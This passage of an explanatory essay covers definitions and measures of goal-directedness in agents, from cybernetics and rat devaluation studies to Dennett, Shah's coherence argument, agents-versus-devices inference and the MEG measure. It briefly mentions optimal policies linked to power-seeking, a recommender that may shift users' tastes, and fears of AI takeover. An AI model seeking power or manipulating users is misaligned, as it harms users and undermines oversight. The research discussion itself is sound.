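# Goal-directedness versus problem-driven behaviour in artificial agents

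## What goals, problems and interests are

An artificial agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a chess program, a warehouse robot, and a large language model that runs commands on a computer and reads the results. Researchers usually describe such agents by their goals. Behaviour is goal-directed when the agent selects it because of the outcome it tends to bring about. People also explain behaviour, especially that of scientists and artists, by the problems that caught their attention. Problem-driven behaviour, as we use the term here, starts from a difficulty or gap that the agent has noticed, and its aim forms, changes or is dropped as the inquiry goes on. The term has no settled technical meaning. Whether artificial agents behave in either way depends partly on what goals and problems are, and engineers, psychologists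 and AI researchers have defined them quite differently.

### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) gave a single account of purpose that covered both animals and machines. The paper grew out of war work. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

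Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not its inner structure. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition. A clock's movement is orderly and its maker had a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because its hands are not moving toward a final condition.

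The torpedo works by negative feedback. It registers the difference between its position and the target's, and uses that error to correct its next movement and reduce the error. If the correction is too strong, the torpedo overshoots, registers an even larger error on the other side, overshoots again and finally misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same growing swings in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands oscillate more and more as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. Some purposeful behaviour involves no correction along the way. A snake, for example, strikes too fast for new information about the frog to alter the movement. Other behaviour adds prediction, as when a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be.

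This account explains purpose without requiring a future event to cause a present one, but it has two gaps. The phrase "may be interpreted" lets the observer choose the final condition, and the paper acknowledges that the definition is vague. The account also doesn't explain where goals come from. Someone else chose the torpedo's target, and the torpedo cannot abandon it.

### Goal-directed action and habit

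Psychologists needed a more precise test of purpose, because a rat that presses a lever for food looks purposeful whether it presses because it expects and wants the food or because pressing in that box has become automatic. The 2021 review *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* reserves the word "action" for behaviour that an animal performs with the goal represented in memory. A habit may still lead to the goal, but the animal performs it without that representation. Long practice can turn an action into a habit.

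Experimenters distinguish goal-directed actions from habits with a procedure called outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson were among those who brought it into use in the 1980s, according to *Place vs. Response Learning*. The animal first learns to press a lever for a food. The experimenter then lowers the food's value, most commonly by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill, or else by letting the animal eat its fill. When the experimenter returns the lever, pressing it no longer produces food, because an unpleasant taste after each press would teach the animal to stop whether or not it had been working towards a goal. If the animal now presses less, the food's value was guiding its behaviour, whereas if it presses as much as before, the pressing was a habit.

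*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) used the gentler version. Mice worked for one flavour of a liquid food and received another flavour elsewhere. Before one test they had 45 minutes to drink the flavour they had worked for, and before another test they had the same time to drink the other flavour. They drank similar amounts both times, so fullness could not explain a difference in pressing between the tests. Mice with only brief training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other.

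The rats in *Stimulus control of habits* did the opposite. After the lithium treatment they ate far fewer sugar pellets, so the devaluation had clearly worked, yet they pressed as much as untreated rats in the unrewarded test. Their dislike of the pellets reduced their pressing only once pellets began to arrive again.

When an animal has two levers for two foods, one number can summarise the result. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* uses a devaluation index, (V − D) / (V + D), where V is the number of presses on the lever for the food that kept its value and D is the number on the other lever. A rat that presses the first lever 30 times and the second 10 times scores 0.5, and a rat that presses both equally scores 0.

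Devaluation is a stricter criterion than feedback. A homing torpedo meets the feedback criterion because it corrects its errors, but it fails the devaluation criterion because it will still sink a ship that has just surrendered, when sinking it is no longer wanted.

### Policy, reward and utility

Three terms from decision theory and machine learning make the same contrast more precise. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions in each situation. If it is probabilistic, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, a reward is a number that the agent receives as it acts, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. A utility function U assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it, and an agent that maximises utility follows the policy with the highest sum, over all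 outcomes, of P(outcome | policy) × U(outcome). A policy trained by reward can fail to match what the agent currently prefers. The rats with the habit, for example, kept following the policy that food had trained after they no longer wanted the food.

Molinaro and Collins (2023) observe in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* that most theories of learning take the goal as given. They define a goal as a representation of a future state that an agent is motivated to realise, and they argue that it affects what the agent attends to, which actions it considers and which results it finds rewarding. Two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing, would differ in all three. Researchers can even compute the reward from the agent's own learning, so that the agent can maximise curiosity. Molinaro and Collins would treat choosing a goal as another decision based on value.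 They admit that this is somewhat circular, because goals help to set the values the agent would use to choose among them.

### Problems with and without a goal state

Early AI research defined a problem partly by its goal. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built the General Problem Solver, described a problem by an initial state, a set of operators that turn one state into another, and a goal state. Solving it means searching for a path from the initial state to the goal state, as Liu and Wang (2026) explain in *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now*. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, all the discs start on one peg and must end up on another, and the player may move one disc at a time but never onto a smaller one. With three discs there are 27 possible states, and the shortest path takes seven moves. Liu and Wang add that reinforcement learning can be described in the same way,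 because finding the policy with the greatest total reward amounts to finding the best path.

Many problems in life do not have this form. Simon called a problem well-structured when its goal, its methods and the test of success are all clear, and ill-structured when someone has to formulate the problem before anyone can start solving it. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) applies this to research, where much of the difficulty is in working out which problems deserve the effort. For example, an astronomer whose survey of galaxies disagrees with theory has a starting state and plenty of permitted operations, such as more telescope time, a new simulation or a check of the instrument, but she has no goal state. Recalibrating the telescope or revising the theory would remove the disagreement, and she cannot tell from the survey alone which to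 aim for. Problem-finding is the work of noticing or formulating a problem that nobody has posed.

In *The Problem with Problems*, Cox (2020) objects to the classical definition of a problem even when a goal state is given. Researchers often test AI planners on toy blocks, giving the program a random arrangement and an instruction to put block A on block B. Cox calls such tasks puzzles, because a human supplies both arrangements, nothing is wrong with the first, and the program has no reason to pursue the second. If the blocks instead form a house with a triangular block as its roof, a missing roof is a problem because rain will ruin whatever is inside.

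He defines a problem as a state of the world that limits an agent's choice of goals or actions, including goals the agent doesn't currently have. For example, uncut lawns and abandoned cars in the street are a problem even for a homeowner who doesn't want to sell, because they take away the option of selling well later.

In the classical scheme, the agent receives a model of the world, a starting state and a goal, and returns a plan. In Cox's formal scheme, the goal is part of the output. The agent receives the state it observes, the state it expected, its background knowledge and a history of its own goals and plans. When the observed and expected states differ, it must infer an explanation of what is wrong, a new goal that would fix it, and a plan for reaching that goal. Cox wrote in 2020 that no existing system could do all of this, and he acknowledged that it is hard to tell true problems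 from minor discrepancies.

Cox's definition still depends on goals, because a situation counts as a problem only if it threatens something the agent wants or might come to want. If the astronomer's odd survey threatens nothing of that kind, Cox would call it a puzzle, even though it could occupy her for years. Problem-driven behaviour in the working sense is broader, since noticing a gap is enough to start it. If she keeps coming back to such anomalies, she has an interest, which is a lasting but changeable tendency to return to one kind of problem. In some robots, an interest is just a computed number that sets how often the robot practises one kind of goal.

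### The art students

The best-known evidence on whether finding problems differs in practice from solving them comes from the School of the Art Institute of Chicago, where the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi watched students draw in the 1960s. They published a book on the study, *The Creative Vision*, in 1976. Csikszentmihalyi (2014), in *The Systems Model of Creativity*, reprints an earlier paper with the details. Thirty-one male third- and fourth-year students came one at a time to a studio where 27 objects lay on a table, among them a bunch of grapes, an antique book, a gear shift and a velvet hat. Each student arranged whichever objects he liked on a second table and drew them until he thought the drawing was finished. The paper specifies no time limit, although Sawyer, in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, says the students had one hour.

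The researchers scored problem-finding from what each student did. Before he started drawing, they looked at how many objects he handled, how he interacted with them and how unusual his choices were, as Kovar (1983) describes in *The Relationship of Perceptual-Cognitive, Affective, and Bio-Social Factors to Artistic Success*. While he drew, they took a photograph every three minutes. Some drawings were recognisable from the first strokes, while others ended up looking nothing like how they began.

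Five artists and critics then rated the drawings without knowing who had made them. Students who had explored more before they started drawing received higher ratings for originality, but not for craftsmanship. This counts against the simplest rival explanation, that these students were just better at drawing. The evidence is not overwhelming, because the judges agreed only loosely (the reliability of the originality ratings was 0.31 for a single judge and 0.69 for all five together) and the finding depends on a difference between originality and craftsmanship ratings that were strongly correlated (0.76).

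The study became famous for its follow-up. Sawyer reports that the researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation and compared their gallery shows, sales and places in museums. Those who had worked in a problem-finding way were far more successful, and eight of the 11 who had shown the least problem finding had left art. HKU's *Problem finding in art*, an extract from an earlier textbook by Sawyer, reports that the researchers traced all 31, so the exact figures need some caution. It also mentions a 1985 replication by Moore with middle-school writers. The exploring may not have caused the success, though, because a student who cared more about art might both explore longer in the studio and stick with a precarious career. After 18 years, Csikszentmihalyi found some of the most promising fine artists working in real estate or remodelling old houses, and one running a plumbing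 business. He concluded that nobody can explain creative success from the individual alone.

Simon doubted that problem-finding was anything special. By Csikszentmihalyi's account, Simon claimed that his computer program could take minutes to repeat discoveries that had taken scientists years, such as the elliptical orbits of the planets, and inferred that creativity is just fast problem-solving. Csikszentmihalyi answered that Simon had given the program the relevant data and the method, and so had turned a discovered problem into a presented one. He seems right on this point, because even if a program solves the problem of finding the law in a table of data, a person has already decided that the table is worth looking at.

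### One researcher, two descriptions

Suppose an ecologist sets out to learn why the trout in a lake are dying. In her second month, she notices that the water holds more oxygen at night than during the day, the opposite of the usual pattern, since algae produce oxygen in sunlight. She spends two years studying the oxygen and publishes a paper on the chemistry of the lake bed.

One can describe her as pursuing a goal, in which case she wanted to explain the deaths and the oxygen looked like a way to do it. One can also describe her as following problems, in which case the readings puzzled her and her aim formed around them. Her notebooks might fit either description, but each implies something different about what she would have done in other circumstances.

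Suppose her colleague proves in the sixth month that a parasite killed the trout. If the oxygen work was a means to explaining the deaths, it has lost its value and she should drop it, much as the briefly trained mice pressed the lever less. If the readings themselves interested her, she will carry on, but she would also carry on out of habit. A more informative case is one in which the sensor turns out to be faulty and the oxygen puzzle disappears. If she is acting out of habit, she will keep taking samples. If her goal is to explain the trout deaths, she will go back to them. If she follows problems, she will turn to whatever still puzzles her, which might have nothing to do with fish.

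If we explain a person's behaviour by her goal, we can always widen the goal afterwards. We might say that someone studying a lake wanted all along to understand lakes, or to be less puzzled. Many different outcomes then fit the explanation, so it doesn't predict any of them. The explanation is testable only if somebody writes down the goal before watching what she does. The same holds for a utility function attributed to a machine.

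## The view that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has goals to the extent that we can predict what it does by assuming that it has them. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. When we play against a chess program, for example, we can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. We could instead take the physical stance and work out each move from the state of the computer's circuits and the laws of physics, but that would take far longer. Unlike the psychologists' definition of a goal-directed action, Dennett's doesn't require the system to represent its goal.

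Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws give us the parabola directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Its policy network, which proposes moves, can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. We can therefore have reason to take the intentional stance towards a system that only reacts to the current board.

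### The any-behaviour objection

A natural way to make Dennett's idea precise is to say that a system has a goal if its behaviour maximises some utility function. But the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every possible behaviour meets this condition, so it can't distinguish systems that have goals from systems that don't.

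Shah was responding to an argument, based on what philosophers call coherence, that very capable AI systems would pursue goals. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap she likes. A trader can sell her three swaps, after which she has the drink she started with and has lost three pence. Coherence arguments generalise this example to show that an agent whose choices break certain rules of consistency is following a strategy that some other strategy beats, and that an agent who keeps the rules behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. A very capable agent would presumably avoid such losses, so some people concluded that it would look like a utility maximiser and would therefore pursue goals.

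Shah accepted that it would look like a utility maximiser, but denied that it would therefore have goals. Take any policy at all, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action. Now define a utility function as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, and no other policy can collect more, so the agent maximises U. This works even for agents that don't seem to be pursuing anything, such as a robot that only twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A", or one that follows a table of actions that somebody filled in at random.

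The trader can't exploit the twitching robot, since it has no preferences to exploit. He may not be exploiting the woman with the drinks either, if we define outcomes broadly enough. Her preferences are circular when the outcomes are drinks. But if outcomes are entire histories, having tea from the start and having tea after three paid swaps are different outcomes, and she may simply prefer the second. Shah notes that the theorem behind the coherence arguments has more content when outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences would concern only snapshots.

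Shah's utility function doesn't suit Dennett's purposes, because we have to know what the robot does before we can write the function down, so it can't help us predict the robot. It has the same fault as saying, after watching the ecologist take two years of oxygen readings, that she had wanted all along to take exactly those readings.

Shah agreed that nobody would build a highly intelligent system that only twitched, but pointed out that this is a fact about builders, not a consequence of the mathematics. He also expected that a system maximising a utility function explicitly written into it would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence can still make some kinds of behaviour more probable without ruling any out. That seems right,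 but the definition must still require more than the existence of a utility function if it is to say that the chess program has a goal and the twitching robot has none.

### What a goal has to add

The goal should also predict behaviour in situations we haven't yet seen. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a table. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the table program now loses to almost anybody. Assuming that a program is trying to win predicts both programs' moves equally well under the old rules, but only the searching program's moves under the new ones.

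The goal should also make the prediction simpler. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, asks us to imagine sending someone a computer program that predicts the twitching robot. We could send a program that prints "twitch" over and over, or one that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that scores highest on Shah's utility function. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate. For a chess program, however, a goal does make prediction simpler. We could calculate its next move by hand from its source code, but in most circumstances we would do better to ask which move helps it to win.

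Fernandez therefore suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it works by treating it as a utility maximiser. Program length depends on the programming language, but changing the language shifts the comparison by at most a fixed amount. He also offers a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to an observer if treating it as a maximiser is the observer's best way of predicting it. Shah objected that many people without technical training have no better model of their laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, yet they need not worry that it will take over the world. This objection works against the looser version, which depends on what the observer knows. It has less force against the shortest-program version, though finding the shortest program that predicts a real system is generally infeasible.

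### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues had already turned this kind of comparison into a calculation. They observe a system's inputs and outputs and weigh two kinds of explanation for its behaviour. The first treats the system as a device, which follows a rule that leads directly from the history so far to the next output. The second treats it as an agent, which has a utility function and mostly chooses whatever best serves it.

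There are many possible devices and many possible agents, so Orseau and colleagues average over each group. Every device on the list assigns some probability to the outputs that the system actually produced. Averaging these probabilities, weighted by how plausible each device was beforehand, gives one number for the device hypothesis, M_d. The same procedure gives M_g for the agent hypothesis. If we start out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

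P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small maze containing red, green, blue and magenta balloons. They steered the triangle themselves to produce whatever behaviour they wanted to test. A device can respond only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, which gives 24 situations and more than 10^14 possible rules for responding to them. An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal. It takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averages over ε so that imperfect agents count too.

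The table gives the results as negative log-likelihoods. A lower number means the hypothesis predicted the path better, and each difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
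| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (probability 0.92) |

The direct trip to the magenta balloon favours the agent hypothesis by odds of more than 900 to 1. The triangle that took almost twice as many steps as it needed still counts as an agent, since the blue balloon is hard to reach and few simple rules would lead a triangle to it. Neither hypothesis predicts the random path well, but the method allows only these two explanations, so it has to favour one of them.

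Orseau and colleagues argue that the triangle which turns at walls need not be described as wanting to avoid them, because the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" describes it just as well. That is a fair use of Dennett's test, but the experiment didn't quite carry it out. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals on the list, so the agent hypothesis could not use that goal to explain the turning.

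Orseau and colleagues also tested a path in which the triangle set off towards one balloon, turned before reaching it, and went to the green one. Under the hypothesis of an agent with a single fixed goal, the path scored 92.1, far worse than the 64.5 for the device hypothesis. When they gave the agent a probability of 1/(t + 1) of switching goals at step t, its score improved to 30.3. Whether the path counts as mechanical or strongly goal-directed therefore depends on whether the agent is allowed to change goals.

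In this scheme, an agent that moves from one problem to another can change its goal and remain an agent, but each change lowers the likelihood of the agent hypothesis. With four goals available, a switch at step 20 divides that likelihood by 84 (one chance in 21 of switching at that moment, and one in four of the new goal being the right one). The longer path towards the new goal then has to make up for this reduction. A triangle that switched every few steps would never do so, and would soon look like a device or like noise. The new goal also has to be on the list from the start. If the triangle formed an aim along the way that was not on the list, the calculation would treat its movements as errors.

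Allowing only four goals rules out Shah's utility function, which is tailored to the observed behaviour. Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version that permits every computable goal and every computable device, but gives each a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of its shortest description. Suppose that a robot makes 100 arbitrary moves, with four options each time. A utility function that rewards exactly those moves takes about 200 bits to describe, so its weight is about 2^−200. A device that lists the moves also takes about 200 bits. Calling the robot an agent therefore gains nothing over calling it a device, which is the right result because its moves are arbitrary.

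In the general version, a device can be any program, including one that contains a planner and a goal. Any agent can therefore be rewritten as a device by adding a description of the planner, so the device explanation can score worse than the agent explanation by at most the fixed penalty for that description. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises devices for the time they take to compute. But it doesn't penalise agents for the time they take to plan, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function. The method answers Shah, but how often it finds agents depends partly on how heavily we choose to penalise planning.

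### Policies that suit many sparse rewards

Shah's utility function must specify a reward for every situation, and it fits only one policy. Xu and Rivera (2024) use both facts in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, where they count a policy as goal-directed if it is close to the best policy for many reward functions, especially sparse ones, which give rewards in only a few places.

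They imagine drawing policies at random. The simplest way is to choose an action at random for each state. Another way is to give every possible transition from one state to the next a random reward between −1 and 1, and then work out the best policy for those rewards. For a sparse reward function, they give random rewards to some of the transitions and roughly nothing to the rest before working out the best policy. The goal-directedness of a policy π is then a ratio, for example

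G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions).

A world with 10 states and four actions in each has 4^10, or about a million, possible policies, so choosing actions at random produces each policy about once in a million draws. If a policy were best for one in every 100,000 random reward functions, its G would be about 10. Every policy is best for some reward function, as Shah said, but a policy that is best only for rewards built to fit it will rarely be best for a random one, so its G will stay low. One can also compare sparse rewards with rewards everywhere. Xu and Rivera expect this to pick out far-sighted policies, because an agent has to plan several steps ahead to reach rewards when there are few of them.

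Nobody can list all the reward functions, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They generate policies with two of these methods, label each policy with the method that produced it, and train the classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, then G = p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9.

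They tested this on 10,000 randomly generated worlds of the size just described, working out the best policy in half of them and picking a policy at random in the other half. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed where it was. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed put less and reached more of the other states. Earlier work had found the same features in optimal policies and linked them to seeking power, since an agent that keeps its options open can serve many different ends.

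Xu and Rivera then tried the idea on Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on arithmetic problems with a correction for every token (a word or piece of a word), and others with corrections for only one or ten random tokens in each text. A classifier using the models' internal activations could correctly rank copies trained on a different set of problems by what share of tokens had been corrected. But this result concerns how the models were trained, and correcting one token in a text only loosely resembles rewarding an agent in one place. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no ground truth about which systems are goal-directed to check their classifiers against. The definition is clear for small worlds, but the experiment is weak evidence that it measures goals in a language model.

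### Measuring the gain over chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take Dennett's wording more literally. They measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is optimising a particular utility function than by assuming it is acting at random. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be to its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it moves either towards the cheese or away from it. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

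To measure the mouse's goal-directedness, we begin with a causal model, a diagram of which things affect which. The position of the cheese, S, affects the mouse's move, D, and together they determine whether the mouse gets the cheese, T. We then choose a variable that might be a decision and another that might be its target. Here we suppose the mouse chooses D for the sake of T, and add a utility function U that is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

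Next we need to know what a mouse with this utility function would do. We can't simply say that it would always go to the cheese, because then only perfect agents could have goals. Instead, we consider every level of success that a mouse could have, from an average utility of −1 to an average of +1. Many policies might achieve a given average, and we take the most random of them, meaning the one with the highest entropy. This is because we want to assume that the mouse achieves that much utility and nothing else about it. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

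π(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the utility the mouse can expect from move d when the cheese is at s, and the sum runs over all its possible moves d′. The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the better move more and more reliably.

Finally, we find the policy of this kind that best predicts the real mouse, and we subtract the accuracy of a random guess. MacDermott and colleagues measure accuracy by the average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what actually happened. In full, with the sum running over all the decisions the agent makes,

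MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π_maxent(D | what the agent observes) − log(1 / number of options) ) ],

where the maximum is over all the most-random policies π_maxent.

For our mouse, the formula gives a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^−β) for moving towards the cheese. The best prediction makes this 0.8, so e^2β = 4 and β = log 2, or about 0.69. The mouse's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The average log-probability of the prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, while a random guess gives log ½ = −0.69. The mouse therefore has a MEG of −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable once we know its goal, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

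MEG measures how fast evidence of a goal builds up. If we watched the 80% mouse 20 times, its sequence of moves would typically be about 47 times more probable under the cheese hypothesis than under chance. For the perfect mouse, the factor would be 2^20, or about a million.

An agent that makes a series of decisions also has to consider what it will do later. MacDermott and colleagues therefore work backwards from the last decision. The value they calculate for each action includes its immediate utility and the value of the choices it leads to, allowing for the fact that the agent will make those choices imperfectly too. To find the right β, we raise β if the real agent earns more utility than the predicted one and lower β if it earns less, until the two match. Predictive accuracy has only one peak as β varies, so the search can't settle on the wrong value.

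### What MEG guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure.

- Multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, makes no difference to MEG.
- MEG is never negative. It is zero for a policy that acts at random, and it reaches its maximum when the agent follows the only optimal policy. The maximum is the sum of log(number of options) over all the decisions.
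- An agent has zero MEG for anything it cannot affect.

The first property matters because a utility scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale. Doubling the utilities, so that cheese is worth +2 and no cheese is worth −2, changes nothing about the mouse. But it changes the predictions of an older method from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, if one simply plugs in a known utility function. That method predicts the perfect mouse with an average log-probability of −0.13 on the original scale and −0.018 on the doubled one. In MEG, β halves when the utilities double, so the prediction stays the same.

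The second property means we should be careful when comparing scores across tasks. One choice between two options allows a score of at most 0.69 nats, while ten choices among four options allow up to 13.9. An agent in a larger task can score higher just because it has more opportunities to show its goal. The third property rules out some silly attributions. If the mouse can't affect the weather, it can't have a positive MEG for sunshine, however regularly it goes out on sunny days.

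Oddly, the first property means that MEG doesn't distinguish liking cheese from disliking it, because the number we multiply by may be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the utility function that rewards getting it, the same as a mouse that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, and a mouse that avoids the cheese every time isn't doing so by accident. They add that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance. The sign seems worth having if we want to say whether the mouse is directed towards the cheese or away from it, though the score is then no longer invariant under negative multipliers.

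They also prove that if an agent can influence a distant outcome only through some nearer state of affairs, it must be at least as goal-directed towards the nearer state as towards the distant outcome. An agent that is working for some result next week will therefore also look as though it wants certain things to be true tomorrow. This lets us find evidence of a goal without waiting until next week, but we can't tell from a high score for tomorrow's state whether the agent wants that state for its own sake or only as a means.

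### When nobody knows the utility function

Usually we don't know what a system might be optimising. For example, we might suspect that a program which recommends videos is changing its users' tastes, without knowing in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest score. If we suspect only that the mouse cares about cheese in some way, we need to consider just three cases: it wants the cheese, wants to avoid it or is indifferent.

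A much richer class of utility functions brings back Shah's problem. If the class includes every function of the agent's own actions, any predictable agent gets the maximum score, including the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would tell us little. Their solution is to consider only utility functions of something that the actions affect. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

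Leaving the actions out works only if the remaining variables don't reveal them. A utility function over a complete record of where the robot's arm has been can reward each twitch, just as Shah's does, but no utility function over the number of boxes packed will make the twitching look purposeful. The score therefore depends heavily on which description a person chooses. If that person leaves out what the agent cares about, the score will be misleadingly low, so a low MEG is weak evidence that a system has no goals.

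### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a grid of four rows and ten columns called CliffWorld. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. The top-row squares between these corners are a cliff, and a wind blows the agent one square further up than it intended with probability 0.3. The agent gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. The researchers calculated MEG for this known reward and for an unknown utility function, which they searched for by training a small neural network that assigns a utility to each square.

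In one experiment the agent acted at random some of the time, and its MEG fell towards zero as its behaviour became more random, as it should. When the probability of acting at random was 0.1, MEG was 2.4 for the known reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. At 0.5 these values were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 0.9 both were below 0.1.

The size of the first drop is more surprising. In another experiment, the agent that made no mistakes scored 37.8 for the known reward, so occasional random moves seem to have cut the score by more than nine-tenths. A likely explanation is that MEG is calculated on the assumption that an imperfect agent makes mistakes that lose little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot. An agent that picks random moves even at the edge of a cliff doesn't fit that assumption. If this is right, MEG can seriously underrate a system that pursues a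 goal but makes mistakes in some other way, as a robot with a faulty motor might.

That other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and then four. The MEG of the best policy for the known reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues explain the overall fall by saying that more policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. With an unknown utility function, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares explained its behaviour better than the reward that had actually determined its policy.

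If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, the utility function that the measure finds need not be the one that the designers used. The search can also miss the utility function that predicts best. With a single goal square, the unknown-utility score averaged 34.3, although the known reward scored 37.8 and a neural network over squares should be able to represent that reward. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the scores for unknown utilities as lower bounds.

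### Prediction within one setting

CliffWorld has 40 squares, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical for much larger systems. The calculation also requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment and see what happens, because watching the agent is not enough to predict what an agent with a given goal would do.

MEG also depends on the situations in which we observe the agent, a limitation that a faster computer wouldn't remove. If the cheese is on the left half of the time, a mouse that has learned to turn left and ignores the cheese gets it half of the time and has a MEG of zero for cheese. If we only ever put the cheese on the left, this mouse gets it every time and scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that follows the smell. The two programs that played noughts and crosses were indistinguishable for the same reason until somebody changed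 the rules.

We can tell the mice apart by moving the cheese. An earlier definition by Kenton and colleagues, which inspired MEG, used this kind of intervention. Under that definition, an agent is a system that adapts when the workings of its environment change. But a system could only count as an agent or not, and MacDermott and colleagues show that the same mouse could be classified either way, depending on how someone had drawn the causal diagram. They suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might separate a system's true goals from those that merely fit its behaviour in one setting, but leave that to future work.

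## The view that goals lie in the observer's model

A MEG score depends on which variables we include in the causal model, which utility functions we allow and where we observe the agent. MacDermott and colleagues treat this as a limitation of their measure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and someone using a different model can get a different score without making a mistake.

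Rajcic and Søgaard start from Dennett's account of goals, on which we may say that a chess program wants to win because saying so helps us predict it. On this account, several descriptions might each predict well in their own contexts, and none would be the one true description. A researcher who accepts this and then claims to have measured the program's goals is again treating goals as hidden things inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard change the maze in the mouse example used by MEG's inventors to show how much depends on the observer's choices.

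### Mazes where the mouse has no influence

In one version there is no cheese, so every route is equally good for getting it, and a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any mouse could. Rajcic and Søgaard worry that a definition based on optimal behaviour would count this mouse as seeking cheese, and would count every agent as pursuing whatever it can't affect.

MEG already avoids this, because an agent provably has zero MEG for anything it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is the highest possible score in this maze, so technically all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. But a score of zero means that the cheese hypothesis predicts the agent's behaviour no better than chance, even when no higher score is possible.

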